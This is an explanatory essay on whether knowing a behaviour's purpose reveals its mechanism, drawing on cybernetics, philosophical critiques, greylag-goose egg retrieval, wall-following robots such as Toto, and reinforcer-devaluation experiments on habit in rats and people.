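Rosenblueth and colleagues say at the start of the paper that their method leaves out the object's inner structure, and Nahas reads them as defining even feedback purely by inputs and outputs. He thinks people who remember the paper as an attempt to mechanise purpose have missed how strange this is. He also quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1945 remark that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input, which is step 2 of the argument that we can learn nothing about mechanism from purposes.

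Still, to say that the error controls the behaviour is to say what affects what. If someone warms the thermometer in her hand, the on-off and proportional controllers will cut the heat, while the timer will take no notice. A feedback loop needs some route by which the temperature of the room can affect the heater. The route could run through a strip of metal that bends as it warms, a chip, or a person who watches a thermometer and works the switch. So conclusion (a) survives, because the loop leaves the materials and much of the procedure open, but (b) is false of any behaviour that is teleological in the paper's sense. (The good regulator theorem makes a stronger claim, that the best regulators must in some sense model what they regulate.)

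### A goal that isn't there, and too many goals

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to nearly every step of the classification. He pointed out that its definition of behaviour counts a static object as behaving if the things around it move. The 1943 paper also never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related to each other in some way. A boulder that rolls downhill ends up in a definite spatial relation to the fence that stops it, so we need some reason not to call the fence its goal. Taylor also suggested that we can't identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We might say that a thermostat is for keeping the room at 20 °C, and not for wearing out its switch, only because we want the room at 20 °C.

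Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that their critic seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their paper. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, one of their answers was that a weapon might be organised in a way that makes it kill innocent people, against its designer's intention. A machine's goal can therefore differ from its maker's. Similarly, a thermostat with a misprinted dial will hold the room at 15 °C even if its owner wants 20 °C.

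In a partial concession, they also revised the classification, according to Nahas, to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This makes the category so broad that calling something purposeful tells us little about how it works. Only the narrower description, that its behaviour is under negative feedback, still tells us much about the mechanism.

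In a 1959 article and a 1963 book, Israel Scheffler raised difficulties for the feedback account of purpose that don't arise in the thermostat example. He describes a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges, a case Tugby discusses at length. If there is no mouse in the house, the cat receives no signals from one and will never reach any final condition with respect to one. Yet it may well be trying to catch a mouse. And since it isn't catching anything, its crouching fits other goals equally well, such as catching a bird.

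The natural repair is to identify the cat's goal by what the cat would have done, but this can credit it with a goal it does not have or miss one it does. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and it was not crouching there for cream. In an example of Tugby's, the owner would have produced some salmon just as the mouse appeared, and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse, though it had been waiting for one. It does not help to add that the cat would have caught the mouse if nothing had got in the way. If "getting in the way" just means stopping the cat from catching the mouse, the same is true of anything, and nobody can list all the possible obstacles in advance. Tugby does not claim to have shown that every such analysis must fail, but he thinks they have failed often enough that we should take seriously the idea that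 goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, which explains what they would do and does not consist in it.

A thermostat can also fail to reach its goal. On a night of −5 °C with the window open, a 4,000-watt heater can keep the room only 20 degrees warmer than the street, so it runs constantly and the room never gets above 15 °C. The thermostat would behave the same way that night whether it was set to 18 °C or 25 °C. We can still find out its setting by watching it in milder weather or by opening the case and looking at its switching points. We can't yet find the cat's goal by looking inside it. Some philosophers have proposed that a goal-directed system always contains an inner representation of its goal, which is goal-directedness in Shea's sense. That representation would determine what the goal was even if the system never reached it. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple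 goal-directed systems could literally contain representations.

Hans Jonas, one of the mid-century critics of cybernetics whom Nahas discusses, raised a different objection about failure. The patient with the tremor has failed to drink, and we call him a patient because he was trying to. In Jonas's view, nothing comparable is true of a machine that oscillates. He may be right that a spilled glass matters to the patient in a way that nothing matters to a thermostat. But this concerns whose goal it is and why it matters, and a feedback loop could still control the patient's hand.

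### Persistence and variety of means

Ernest Nagel, who defended the inference from photosynthesis to chlorophyll, tried to define directed behaviour without relying on signals from a goal. As Tugby summarises his view, a system is "directively organized" towards an outcome if its behaviour has two features:

- **Plasticity:** it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different causal paths.
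- **Persistence:** when something disturbs it, within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A disturbance here is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. A falcon meets both conditions, since it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves. The system that keeps a human body at about 37 °C also meets them. Both conditions are defined without reference to what anybody wants, and a system that came together by accident could satisfy them.

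The timed heater shows why plasticity isn't enough. On an ordinary day it will bring a room at 10 °C up to 20 °C and let a room at 30 °C cool to the same temperature, so it reaches one outcome from many starting points. But it makes no compensating change when someone opens the window. The definition therefore depends mostly on persistence, which in turn depends on the idea of compensating, and that idea is difficult to define.

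*Explaining Actions* (Grigore, 2022) examines this difficulty in the work of Arthur Collins, who used compensation to explain human action without appealing to causes. Collins's model is a helmsman who counters each gust and swell so that the boat keeps its heading. He extends the idea even to someone who turns on a light, arguing that the light wouldn't have come on by itself and that the person would have tried something else if the switch had failed. Grigore objects that a constant outcome in varying circumstances could be a coincidence, just as a mathematical function can give the same value for every input. A deep cellar, for example, stays at about the same temperature in summer and winter, but nothing in it corrects the temperature. The obvious way to distinguish the thermostat from the cellar is to say that a change in temperature *causes* the thermostat's correction. Collins can't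 easily use that answer, because he prefers to leave open whether a shift in the wind causes what the helmsman does.

### When mechanism wins

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor) treated teleological and mechanistic laws as competitors. Under a teleological law, roughly, a hungry animal does whatever will get it food, so it climbs or digs when doing so will lead to food. If a mechanistic law covers the same events, it is more basic and displaces the teleological one. On this view, all explanations by purpose could be displaced, since physiologists may one day explain every movement an animal makes.

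Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, builds on Charles Taylor's account but corrects its law that an animal does whatever will get it food. The law should say that the animal does what it registers as a way of getting food. Bennett could arrange to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and the animal would go hungry unless it somehow learned of the arrangement.

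He then accepts that every single movement may have a mechanistic explanation. His unity condition concerns what covers the whole class of movements. If one teleological generalisation and one mechanistic generalisation cover the same class, "mechanism wins", and it may also win if it needs two or three. But if no single mechanistic generalisation covers the class, the teleological one has picked out a pattern we would otherwise miss, and we are entitled to use it.

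Bennett asks us to imagine an animal that regularly escapes from leopards. Suppose we discover that it makes the same kind of muscular movement whenever it meets a certain kind of smell, which a chemist could define without mentioning leopards. If that rule covers every escape, we should stop saying that the animal acts to avoid leopards. To test whether it does, we would give the animal other evidence of a leopard, such as a sound, or put it where the usual movement would not save it. If it still escapes, perhaps after a few trials to learn from, the generalisation about leopards covers escapes that the rule about smells does not.

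The thermostat fails the test because "the switch closes at 19 °C and opens at 21 °C" describes everything the on-off controller does, without mentioning a goal of keeping the room near 20 °C. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* makes this argument with Fahrenheit figures and concludes that the account of the thermostat in terms of wants and beliefs is false, even if philosophers find it stimulating. Dennett is more willing to accept such talk. The proportional controller also fails, because rules that differ only in the setting of a few parameters count as one rule. A torpedo that simply turns its rudder according to the direction of a sound fails too, so the 1943 paper's leading example of a purposeful machine has no genuine purpose by this standard.

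An animal that hunts rabbits is likely to pass the test. It tracks them by sight, smell and sound, and it runs, digs, leaps or keeps still as the situation requires. A physiologist could explain each episode, but anything those explanations had in common would probably also be found in explanations of behaviour unrelated to food. Knowing that the animal hunts rabbits also lets us predict that it will go after the next one by one means or another.

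Davidson objected that on this view an animal could stop qualifying for an explanation by purpose merely because somebody discovered a single mechanism. Bennett replies that Davidson misunderstood him. If there is a single mechanism, the explanation was wrong all along, and the discovery only reveals the error. On this reply, whether an explanation by purpose is true depends on facts about mechanism that nobody may yet know. The reply also rules out (b), since a true explanation of this kind excludes every mechanism that links one kind of input to one kind of movement.

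Christopher Peacocke objected to that exclusion because it means a creature with only one way of catching flies can't be acting intentionally. Bennett answers that it depends on what "one way" means. If one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, he sees no strong reason to credit the creature with wants and beliefs, but if the creature makes the same movement in response to many kinds of clue, it satisfies the unity condition anyway.

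In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he also came to think that the unity condition wasn't sufficient. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for its own reason, and by coincidence they are the only cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. It is then true that Joe hates every city he knows with a ward system, but this doesn't explain why he hates Detroit, and it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across. Likewise, an animal might by chance have many separate mechanisms that all get it food. For its goal to explain anything, there must be a reason why the mechanisms occur together. That reason could be natural selection, if the animal inherited the mechanisms because they got its ancestors food, or it could be the animal's own ability to learn.

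Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that purpose in the full sense requires a particular kind of control, while Bennett holds that no single mechanism can account for the behaviour. The two views are compatible if an animal pursues a goal through many feedback loops. But it is not always clear how to count mechanisms. Bennett quotes Descartes, who called reason a "universal instrument" and thought that no machine could have enough separate parts to do what reason does. Bennett replies that a universal instrument has to be a collection of particular ones, packed closely together and perhaps sharing most of their matter. The robot that planned its route to the charger on a map is a difficult case for this reply. Its one planning program can find routes through corridors that its programmer never thought of. An engineer would call that program one mechanism, and then the robot seems to fail Bennett's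 test, even though it is goal-directed in Shea's sense. If we count a separate mechanism for every kind of situation the program can handle, the robot may pass, but then we learn very little about how it is built by counting its mechanisms.

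## A goose retrieving its egg and a robot following a wall: the argument from form

The mechanisms behind a purpose are easier to count once someone has divided the behaviour into its parts. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology, did this with a greylag goose retrieving an egg from outside her nest. Their analysis, published as *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), became a popular textbook example. It also supports the argument from form, because a movement may divide into quite different parts from those its purpose would lead us to expect. Other writers later made a similar point about robots and extended it to human thought.

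### The missing egg

When a nesting goose notices an egg on the ground nearby, she looks away and then looks back. She stretches out her neck, hooks the underside of her bill over the far side of the egg and draws it towards the nest. Eggs don't roll straight, so she also moves her bill from side to side to stop the egg slipping away.

Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away after the goose had started to pull. She went on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it, but the sideways movements stopped.

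They concluded that the retrieval has two components that are controlled differently. The drawing-in movement is an instinctive pattern. The sight of the egg triggers it, and it then runs to its end even if the egg slips away. The balancing is a taxis, a movement that a stimulus continues to steer. The stimulus is the egg pressing on the bill, so the steering stops when the egg is gone. If this is right, a goose retrieving something that rolled perfectly straight would hardly need to move her bill sideways.

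Some descriptions treat the two components as one. In a biology tutorial from Macmillan, the goose continues a side-to-side movement all the way to the nest even after someone has taken the egg. If that were right, the retrieval would be a single fixed sequence, and the case would show only that a movement can continue after it stops serving its purpose. The title of the 1938 paper fits the two-part account much better, since it pairs a taxis with an instinctive pattern.

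"She did it to get the egg back" applies to both the pull and the balancing. Someone who knew only that purpose would probably guess that one process controlled the whole action. But a few years later, Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished a snake's strike from a torpedo's steering, and that distinction separates the two parts of the goose's action. The pull resembles the strike, because nothing corrects it once it has begun, and the balancing resembles the torpedo's steering.

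Still, the purpose is some guide to the mechanism. If we know that a goose has to bring an egg across rough ground, we can predict that something will correct the egg's course, and the goose's balancing movements do this. But we would also expect the goose to stop pulling if the egg were removed, and it doesn't.

### Movements and consequences

Robert Hinde, a British zoologist, distinguished two ways of describing behaviour. An observer can describe the movements (the goose extends her neck, lowers her bill and draws it back) or their consequence (she returns the egg to the nest). The description by consequence is shorter, and it would also cover a goose that scooped the egg in with a wing. But it doesn't separate the pull from the balancing, and it is false of a goose that keeps pulling in the same way after the egg has disappeared.

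Ethologists usually group together movements that look alike. According to *The ethological approach to aggression* (1980), an editorial in *Psychological Medicine*, this works well for feeding and grooming but would be hopeless for aggression, which takes too many forms. Most people who study aggression want to know what causes it, and would ideally define it by the stimuli, internal states and nerve circuits that produce it. But they seldom know these in advance, so they usually define it by its consequences.

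In 1974 Hinde defined aggression as "behaviour directed toward causing physical injury to another individual". The words "directed toward" make this partly a definition by purpose, although the editorial treats it as a definition by effects alone. It covers a stag that charges a rival and misses, but not a cow that accidentally treads on her calf.

A class defined like this can easily include behaviours with different causes, which is why Hinde excluded warfare and predation. Many ethologists doubted that studying rats that kill mice would reveal much about fighting, because a rat's attack on a mouse probably has different causes from its attack on another rat. An animal cornered by a rival may bite hard, but according to the editorial its defence has more in common with fleeing than with attacking. Even the same kind of fight can have different causes in different species. The hormones that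 affect aggression vary with the circumstances in which each species needs to fight.

Lorenz was too quick to infer a mechanism. In *On Aggression* he proposed an innate aggressive drive, which builds up while an animal is not fighting and runs down when it fights. He based this partly on an analogy with feeding and drinking, which do become more likely the longer an animal goes without them, because they correct a shortage in the body. Animals that have lived alone do fight more readily, as his theory implies, but they may only have lost their habituation to company, in which case no drive has built up.

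The editorial also contains an argument against conclusion (b), the claim that a purpose does not narrow the range of mechanisms. Killing prey and fighting a rival can involve very similar movements, because there are limited ways for one animal to injure another. The editorial still predicts that their nerve circuits and physiology will differ, because they serve different functions. Here purpose is a better guide to the mechanism than form, which is misleading. The inference is only probable, and the editorial acknowledges that the two mechanisms may have much in common. But it shows that aggression is a problem largely because the class is so broad. "Killing prey", "driving off a rival" and "escaping when cornered" are also purposes, and they probably match the different causes of the behaviour more closely than "causing injury" does.

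### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Tinbergen set out four kinds of question for biologists to ask about behaviour. Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, lists them as causation, ontogeny (development in the individual), adaptive function and evolution. Martin and Bateson put them in plainer words in *Measuring Behaviour*. We can ask each of them about the goose.

| Tinbergen's term | Plain question | Asked of the goose |
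|---|---|---|
| Causation | How does it work? | What sets off the pull, and what steers the bill? |
| Ontogeny | How did it develop? | Does a young goose have to practise? |
| Adaptive function | What is it for? | What do geese gain by retrieving eggs? |
| Evolution | How did it evolve? | From which movements of earlier birds did it come? |

An action's purpose answers a question about its function, but even a correct answer to that question doesn't explain what causes the action. We could know exactly how many goslings a goose gains by retrieving her eggs and still not know that separate mechanisms control the pull and the balancing.

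But Tinbergen did not keep the questions entirely apart. He called his classification pragmatic rather than logical, and he wanted biologists to give each question equal attention and to integrate the answers. He also had reason to be careful about causation. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), he had described instinct as a built-in motivational system that worked somewhat like a hydraulic machine. Critics objected that nothing in physiology made this credible, and Beer reports that Tinbergen largely conceded the point.

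### A robot without a rule for walls

An engineer who wants a robot to follow walls can also begin with that consequence, and might write one program that recognises a wall, another that works out its direction and a third that steers parallel to it. In *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, Matarić (1990) instead gave Toto, a robot that measured distances by sonar, a collection of reflex-like rules. None of these rules was an instruction to follow a wall, but together they made Toto trace the boundaries of rooms and objects.

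A simplified set of rules in the same style shows how this can happen. Suppose that a robot has one distance sensor facing forward and two on each side, one near the front and one near the rear. It applies these rules several times a second:

1. Drive forward, but if anything is within 30 cm straight ahead, back off a little and turn towards the clearer side.
2. If the front sensor on one side reads less than 40 cm, turn ten degrees away from that side.
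3. If the rear sensor on one side reads less than 80 cm but the front sensor on that side reads more, turn ten degrees towards that side.

On an open floor, the robot drives straight ahead. If it approaches a wall on its right at an angle, the front right sensor soon reads less than 40 cm, and rule 2 turns the robot left until it is heading slightly away from the wall. As it drifts outwards, the front right sensor reads more than 80 cm while the rear one still reads less, so rule 3 turns the robot back in. This cycle repeats, and the robot weaves along the wall, roughly 40 to 80 cm from it.

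If another wall blocks the way, rule 1 turns the robot towards the corner's open side, and it follows the new wall. If the wall ends, the front sensor stops detecting it before the rear one does, and rule 3 starts turning the robot round the corner. The same rules would take it along a row of filing cabinets or in circles round a thick pillar. The wall-following depends on the rules, the robot's shape and the surroundings together, so nobody could find it by reading the rules one at a time.

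Rodney Brooks, who supervised Matarić's doctoral thesis at MIT, describes this way of building robots as a reversal of the traditional one. Engineers had combined functions such as planning and learning to produce the robot's behaviour. He and his colleagues started with simple behaviours, each connecting sensing to action, and the functions emerged from their combination.

The wall-following does have something to do with the robot's inner organisation. Rules 2 and 3 together resemble the on-off thermostat, with distance in place of temperature. If we swap the limits of 40 and 80 cm, so that the robot turns away at 80 cm and turns back only at 40, it will steer clear of walls. Whoever chooses the numbers therefore needs to have walls in mind, even though none of the rules refers to them.

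Besides tracing boundaries, Toto could pick out landmarks from the way it was moving, using a second layer of its control system. For example, this layer could register a wall on the right when the robot moved steadily with something close on that side. A third layer linked the landmarks into a map. To find the shortest route to a landmark, Toto passed activation through the map from one landmark to the next. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* describes more than 40 trials in a cluttered office over two months, in which a marker attached to the robot's base drew its path on the tiled floor.

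"Toto is following the wall" can be true because of the reflex-like rules alone. "Toto is following the wall in order to reach the far corridor" implies that the map is involved too, if it means that Toto is on its way to a chosen landmark. We could test this by altering the links in the map, which should change Toto's route but not how it keeps to a wall. The robot usually serves as an example of how little a purpose tells us about inner organisation, but it also contains a representation that a more specific purpose would help us find.

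### Tasks and natural units

Hendriks-Jansen (1996), in *Catching Ourselves in the Act*, draws on Matarić's and Brooks's robots to develop a general theory of how to explain behaviour. He rejects the orthodox view in cognitive science that an explanation of the mind rests on a formal description of a task and an account of how something carries it out. Marr's approach to vision is a clear example of this view.

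The goose and the robot suggest an argument for rejecting it:

1. Someone who explains behaviour by its task divides the task into smaller tasks and looks for a part of the mechanism that performs each.
2. The division comes from an observer's description of what the behaviour achieves.
3. The mechanism need not have parts that match. Nothing in the three-rule robot recognises walls, and "getting the egg back" does not separate the goose's pull from her balancing.
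4. So a description of the task does not give us the natural units of the behaviour.

The conclusion follows if it means only that we can't assume the units match, but not if it means that task descriptions are useless for finding them. Someone studying the goose who asks how the egg stays on course will look for something that steers, and will find the balancing movements. Inferring the second conclusion from the first is the same mistake as inferring (b) from (a).

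Hendriks-Jansen's alternative is interactive emergence, in which a pattern arises from simple activities as a creature engages with its surroundings. Pickover, reviewing the book, illustrates the idea with a robot that follows walls without any internal representation of a wall. The robot never follows the same wall in quite the same way twice, but its behaviour still singles out walls as a meaningful feature of its environment.

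Hendriks-Jansen uses history to explain why a creature has these activities. He looks for natural units in a species' typical activity patterns, and he uses natural selection to justify treating them as natural. For humans, he adds a cultural environment of artefacts, language and what he calls "intentional scaffolding" by adults. Suppose a baby stretches out her hand towards a toy that is too far away, and her father takes this as a request and gives her the toy. If this happens often enough, the baby may come to stretch out her hand *as* a request. The father's explanation may have been false at first, but he helped to make it true by acting on it. On this kind of account, ascribing a purpose to behaviour can help cause that behaviour, at least in people.

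One difficulty with looking for the units in the form of the behaviour is that ethologists agree that animals have fairly distinct patterns of movement, but have not agreed on what to call them. A chapter in *How Animals Communicate* gives the bucking of a horse and the bowing of a pigeon as examples, and recounts how a conference settled on "fixed action pattern", after which Tinbergen changed to "typical form" and Lorenz tried further names. This dispute suggests that it isn't obvious what makes something a unit, though it doesn't show that the patterns are unreal.

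The other difficulty comes from robotics. In her doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) built more complicated behavior from "basic behaviors", which she defined as control laws that achieve particular goals and combine well with one another. Her units were therefore partly defined by what they achieve. Hendriks-Jansen could answer that an engineer's units match her goals because she made them match, and that nobody did this for a goose. But natural selection also tends to preserve traits that achieve something, so we can't rule out a similar match in animals.

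### The agent inside the agent

The Dutch philosopher Fred Keijzer thinks that cognitive scientists tend to mistake a description of behaviour for a mechanism. In everyday life we picture a person as someone who looks around, consults what she knows, makes a plan and carries it out. In *Representation and behavior*, Keijzer (2001) argues that cognitive scientists use this picture as a model of the inner machinery that produces behaviour. He calls the result the Agent Theory, according to which a brain works in basically the same way as a whole person, with representations of its own to consult.

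Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described thought as a model of the outside world. A thinker translates events into symbols, reasons from them to other symbols and translates the result back into events. Christopher Longuet-Higgins built a robot that does something similar with almost no parts. It moves about on a table and rings a bell at the edge, though it has no sensor for edges. Its main wheels drive two small wheels, which move a piece of sandpaper underneath the robot. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table, and the position of the small wheels on it matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel meets a ridge at the edge of the sandpaper, it closes a circuit that rings the bell.

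A robot that felt for the table's edge with a whisker would ring its bell in the same places as Longuet-Higgins's robot, which relies on a piece of sandpaper that matches the table. If someone sawed a piece off the table, the whisker robot would ring its bell at the new edge, but Longuet-Higgins's robot would drive off the end without ringing, because its sandpaper would still match the old table.

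Keijzer accepts that machines with inner models can exist, but he objects to treating such a model as the source of the order in behaviour, with the body merely carrying out its instructions. To cross a city, for instance, a person doesn't usually need a detailed inner plan of it. She only needs to recognise a few places where she has to turn, and can follow the streets in between.

Keijzer proposes self-organisation as a better foundation. When a pan of oil is heated from below, the oil can begin to circulate in regular rolls. The temperature difference between the bottom and the top determines whether the rolls form, but it does not describe them. Physicists call such a quantity a control parameter. Unlike the oil, living things can change some of their own control parameters, as when cells switch genes on and off. Keijzer suggests that internal states of the nervous system might similarly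 steer behaviour by nudging processes already under way.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that some behaviour is "representation-hungry". A person can work towards a goal for months with nothing in front of her to guide each step, and it is hard to see how she could do this without representing the goal. Keijzer replies that internal control parameters could guide her, but he mainly argues that this is possible and doesn't show that people actually work this way. His reply also depends on his strict definition of a representation as part of an inner model. Under a looser definition, the parameters might count as an unfamiliar kind of representation.

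Keijzer gives a good reason not to picture the mechanism as a small agent. But when Joan sets off for wine that is out of sight, something in her must still depend on where she last saw the bottle and affect where she goes, even if it is nothing like a map and no planner reads it.

### Why the movement is there

Nothing so far explains why geese have the pull, or why anyone would give a robot those three rules. The American philosopher Larry Wright argued in the 1970s that this is just what a purpose explains. On his analysis, a creature does B in order to bring about G if two conditions hold:

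- B tends to bring about G.
- B is there *because* it tends to bring about G.

The second condition can be met without the future affecting the past. Geese retrieve eggs today because earlier geese that did so lost fewer of them and passed the movement on to their offspring. A designer's choice can also satisfy the condition, as can learning, which works as a kind of selection within one lifetime.

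Wright's analysis is a serious reply to the argument from form, which treats a behaviour's consequences as separate from the form of whatever produces it. For Wright, the consequences are part of why that form exists. The analysis also accounts well for behaviour that fails. The goose whose egg has gone is still pulling in order to retrieve it, because the pull tends to bring eggs back and exists for that reason. The same explanation applies to the cat at the empty mousehole.

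Wright's conditions may be too easy to satisfy. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas leaking from a broken hose in his laboratory but is knocked out by the gas before he can repair it. The break releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, but nobody would say that it is there in order to release gas. Many philosophers have responded by requiring a history in which the trait was copied or kept because of its effects. The pull of the goose's neck has such a history, but the break in the hose does not.

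A greater limitation for our question is that identical mechanisms can have different histories. Suppose one engineer chooses the limits of 40 and 80 cm so that her robot will follow walls. Another arrives at the same rules while trying to stop his robot getting stuck, and doesn't notice that it also follows walls. On Wright's analysis, only the first robot has the rules in order to follow walls, and nobody could discover this by taking the robots apart. If the second engineer later notices the wall-following and keeps the rules because of it, his robot acquires the purpose without any change to its program.

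Selection also leaves some of the form unexplained. The benefit of retrieving eggs doesn't explain why geese use the bill rather than a wing, which is the same difficulty we met with equivalent pumps. To explain that, we would need to know which movements earlier birds already had and which changes were possible for them. The benefit also doesn't explain how the movement works in a goose today. The sight of the egg and its pressure on the bill control her movement, and her ancestors' success affects her only through the body she inherited.

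A history of selection tells us roughly what a mechanism had to be good at. Geese have always had to deal with uneven ground and eggs that swerve, so we can expect them to have some way of correcting the egg's course. But eggs presumably seldom vanish halfway to the nest, so a goose that stopped pulling when this happened would have left hardly any more offspring than one that carried on, and selection could have produced either. Lorenz thought instinctive actions in general are like this. A simple combination of stimuli is enough to release one, as long as that combination normally occurs only when the action is useful. In other situations, the animal may fail completely. Lorenz and Tinbergen could separate the pull from the balancing because they put the goose in a situation her ancestors had hardly ever met.

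## A rat pressing a lever: telling goal-directed action from habit

Lorenz and Tinbergen worked out how a goose retrieves an egg by taking the egg away. Psychologists use a similar method on rats, but they change how much the rat wants the food it is working for. A hungry rat in a box soon learns to press a lever that delivers food, and anyone watching would say it presses the lever to get the food. The experiments test that explanation as a claim about mechanism.

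### Two mechanisms behind one press

The rat may press the lever out of habit, which psychologists describe as a link between a stimulus and a response. According to the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike put forward in 1911, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. After enough food rewards, the sight of the lever produces a press through a connection that holds no information about the food.

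Alternatively, the rat may press because it knows that pressing brings pellets and it wants pellets now. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) illustrates the difference with a light switch. One person flicks it because she needs light to read. Another flicks it because he has walked into a dark room, and he may keep flicking it for days after it has broken.

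"It presses in order to get food" is true of both rats on Wright's analysis, since each presses today because pressing got it food before. Only the second rat is goal-directed in Shea's sense, although both rats press while the pellets are good.

A toy model shows how to separate goal-directed action from habit. The habit has strength *h*, and after each press *h* moves a tenth of the way towards the value of whatever followed. The goal-directed tendency has strength *p* × *v*, where *p* is how firmly the rat expects a press to produce a pellet and *v* is what a pellet is worth to it now. All three quantities are 1 at the end of training. An experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat while it is away from the lever, so *v* falls to 0. The goal-directed tendency disappears at once, but *h* is still 1, because only the results of pressing can change it.

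| Tendency to press | Habit, food still good | Habit, food spoiled | Goal-directed, food still good | Goal-directed, food spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After ten presses without food | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| After ten presses with food | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why researchers run the test without food. If pellets still arrived, a rat pressing out of habit would also slow down once they were spoiled, because each press would now produce something worthless. The two groups would then differ whichever mechanism produced the pressing. Without food, habits weaken at the same rate in both groups, so any difference in pressing has to come from what the rats knew before the test began.

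### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second.

The experimenters then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other group an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to follow a meal of the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group.

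The free food makes the comparison fair because both groups had acquired an aversion, so feeling ill in general cannot explain why one of them pressed less. In a later test, in which pressing could earn food again, Adams and Dickinson also confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The alternation in the second experiment meant that both foods came in the same sessions. This addresses the possibility that the box put the rats off by reminding them more of the earned food than of the free food.

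No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet that it found sickening. The rats must therefore have learned separately that pressing produced this food and that the food was now bad, and then combined the two. A mechanism made up only of links from situations to movements could not do that. So if "in order to get food" means that the rat's pressing depends on the food's current value, the explanation does narrow the range of possible mechanisms, contrary to (b).

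The experiment still doesn't show whether the rat recalls the taste of the pellet or has only a faint feeling of disgust when it is about to press. It also doesn't show whether the rat works through a chain of expected events or takes a single step from the press to the food, or which nerve cells are involved.

### When pressing becomes a habit

Nelson describes an earlier experiment by Adams that had the opposite result. In 1980 Adams trained rats for five days to press for sucrose pellets. In one session every press earned a pellet, and in four half-hour sessions pellets became available at intervals averaging one minute. He then paired the pellets with lithium chloride. When he tested the rats without giving them pellets for pressing, they pressed as readily as rats that still liked the pellets. Once pressing earned pellets again, they pressed less, so the aversion had taken hold. Nelson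 suggests that five days of training may have been enough to create a habit.

In 1982 Adams reported that extensive training could make pressing habitual even when every press earned food. The standard account is that a rat's pressing begins as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with repetition. Lesion studies support the idea that these are two systems, since damage to different parts of a rat's brain affects goal-directed action and habit separately. If this is right, the same rat can press the same lever for the same food early and late in training, with a different mechanism in control each time.

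The amount of training is an unreliable guide to which mechanism is in control. Colwill and Rescorla (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, found that the value of the food could still affect what well-practised rats did. One proposed explanation is that habits form when an animal has little experience of extra effort earning extra reward. For example, if a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat gets roughly one pellet a minute whether it presses ten times a minute or thirty. By contrast, if one press in twenty earns a pellet on average, the slower rat gets one pellet every two minutes and the faster rat gets three.

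In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules of the second kind, where the number of presses determines the food. The rats' goal-directed control of the lever seemed to grow with practice. Nelson, who compared both kinds of schedule, connects habits with steady rates of pressing. When he disrupted a well-established routine by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, the rats became sensitive to the value of the food again.

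### Looking for habits in people

In a 2009 study of only 31 people, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have produced habits in humans. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five failed attempts to show that extra training makes people's behaviour habitual. In one of these, 74 students at Cambridge learned to avoid an unpleasant electric shock to either wrist by pressing the pedal on the same side. A rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned them which shock was coming, and one in the centre meant that they were safe. One group of 36 had six training trials and another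 of 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students that they would get no more shocks there and gave them nine test trials without any shocks at all. Someone with a strong habit should have gone on pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but longer training did not make this more common. Two of the other failures were attempts to repeat Tricomi's result.

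Two later groups also failed to repeat the result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day of training. The groups suggested that the task may create habits so quickly that two more days of training make no difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that many participants still wanted the snack. A person might stop eating before she is full because she doesn't want to look greedy, or keep pressing keys once she is full because she is bored or wants crisps for later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by changing it from a gain to a loss. They analysed 107 people, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. The length of training again made no difference, but now most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who carried on tended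 to be those for whom the devaluation had worked poorly, and some had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern in an unplanned reanalysis of the data from the two earlier groups.

Continuing to press during the test is evidence of a habit only if the person no longer wants the outcome. This is why the experimenters checked the rats' aversions. The same check is harder with people, who may have plans for the crisps that the experimenters don't know about.

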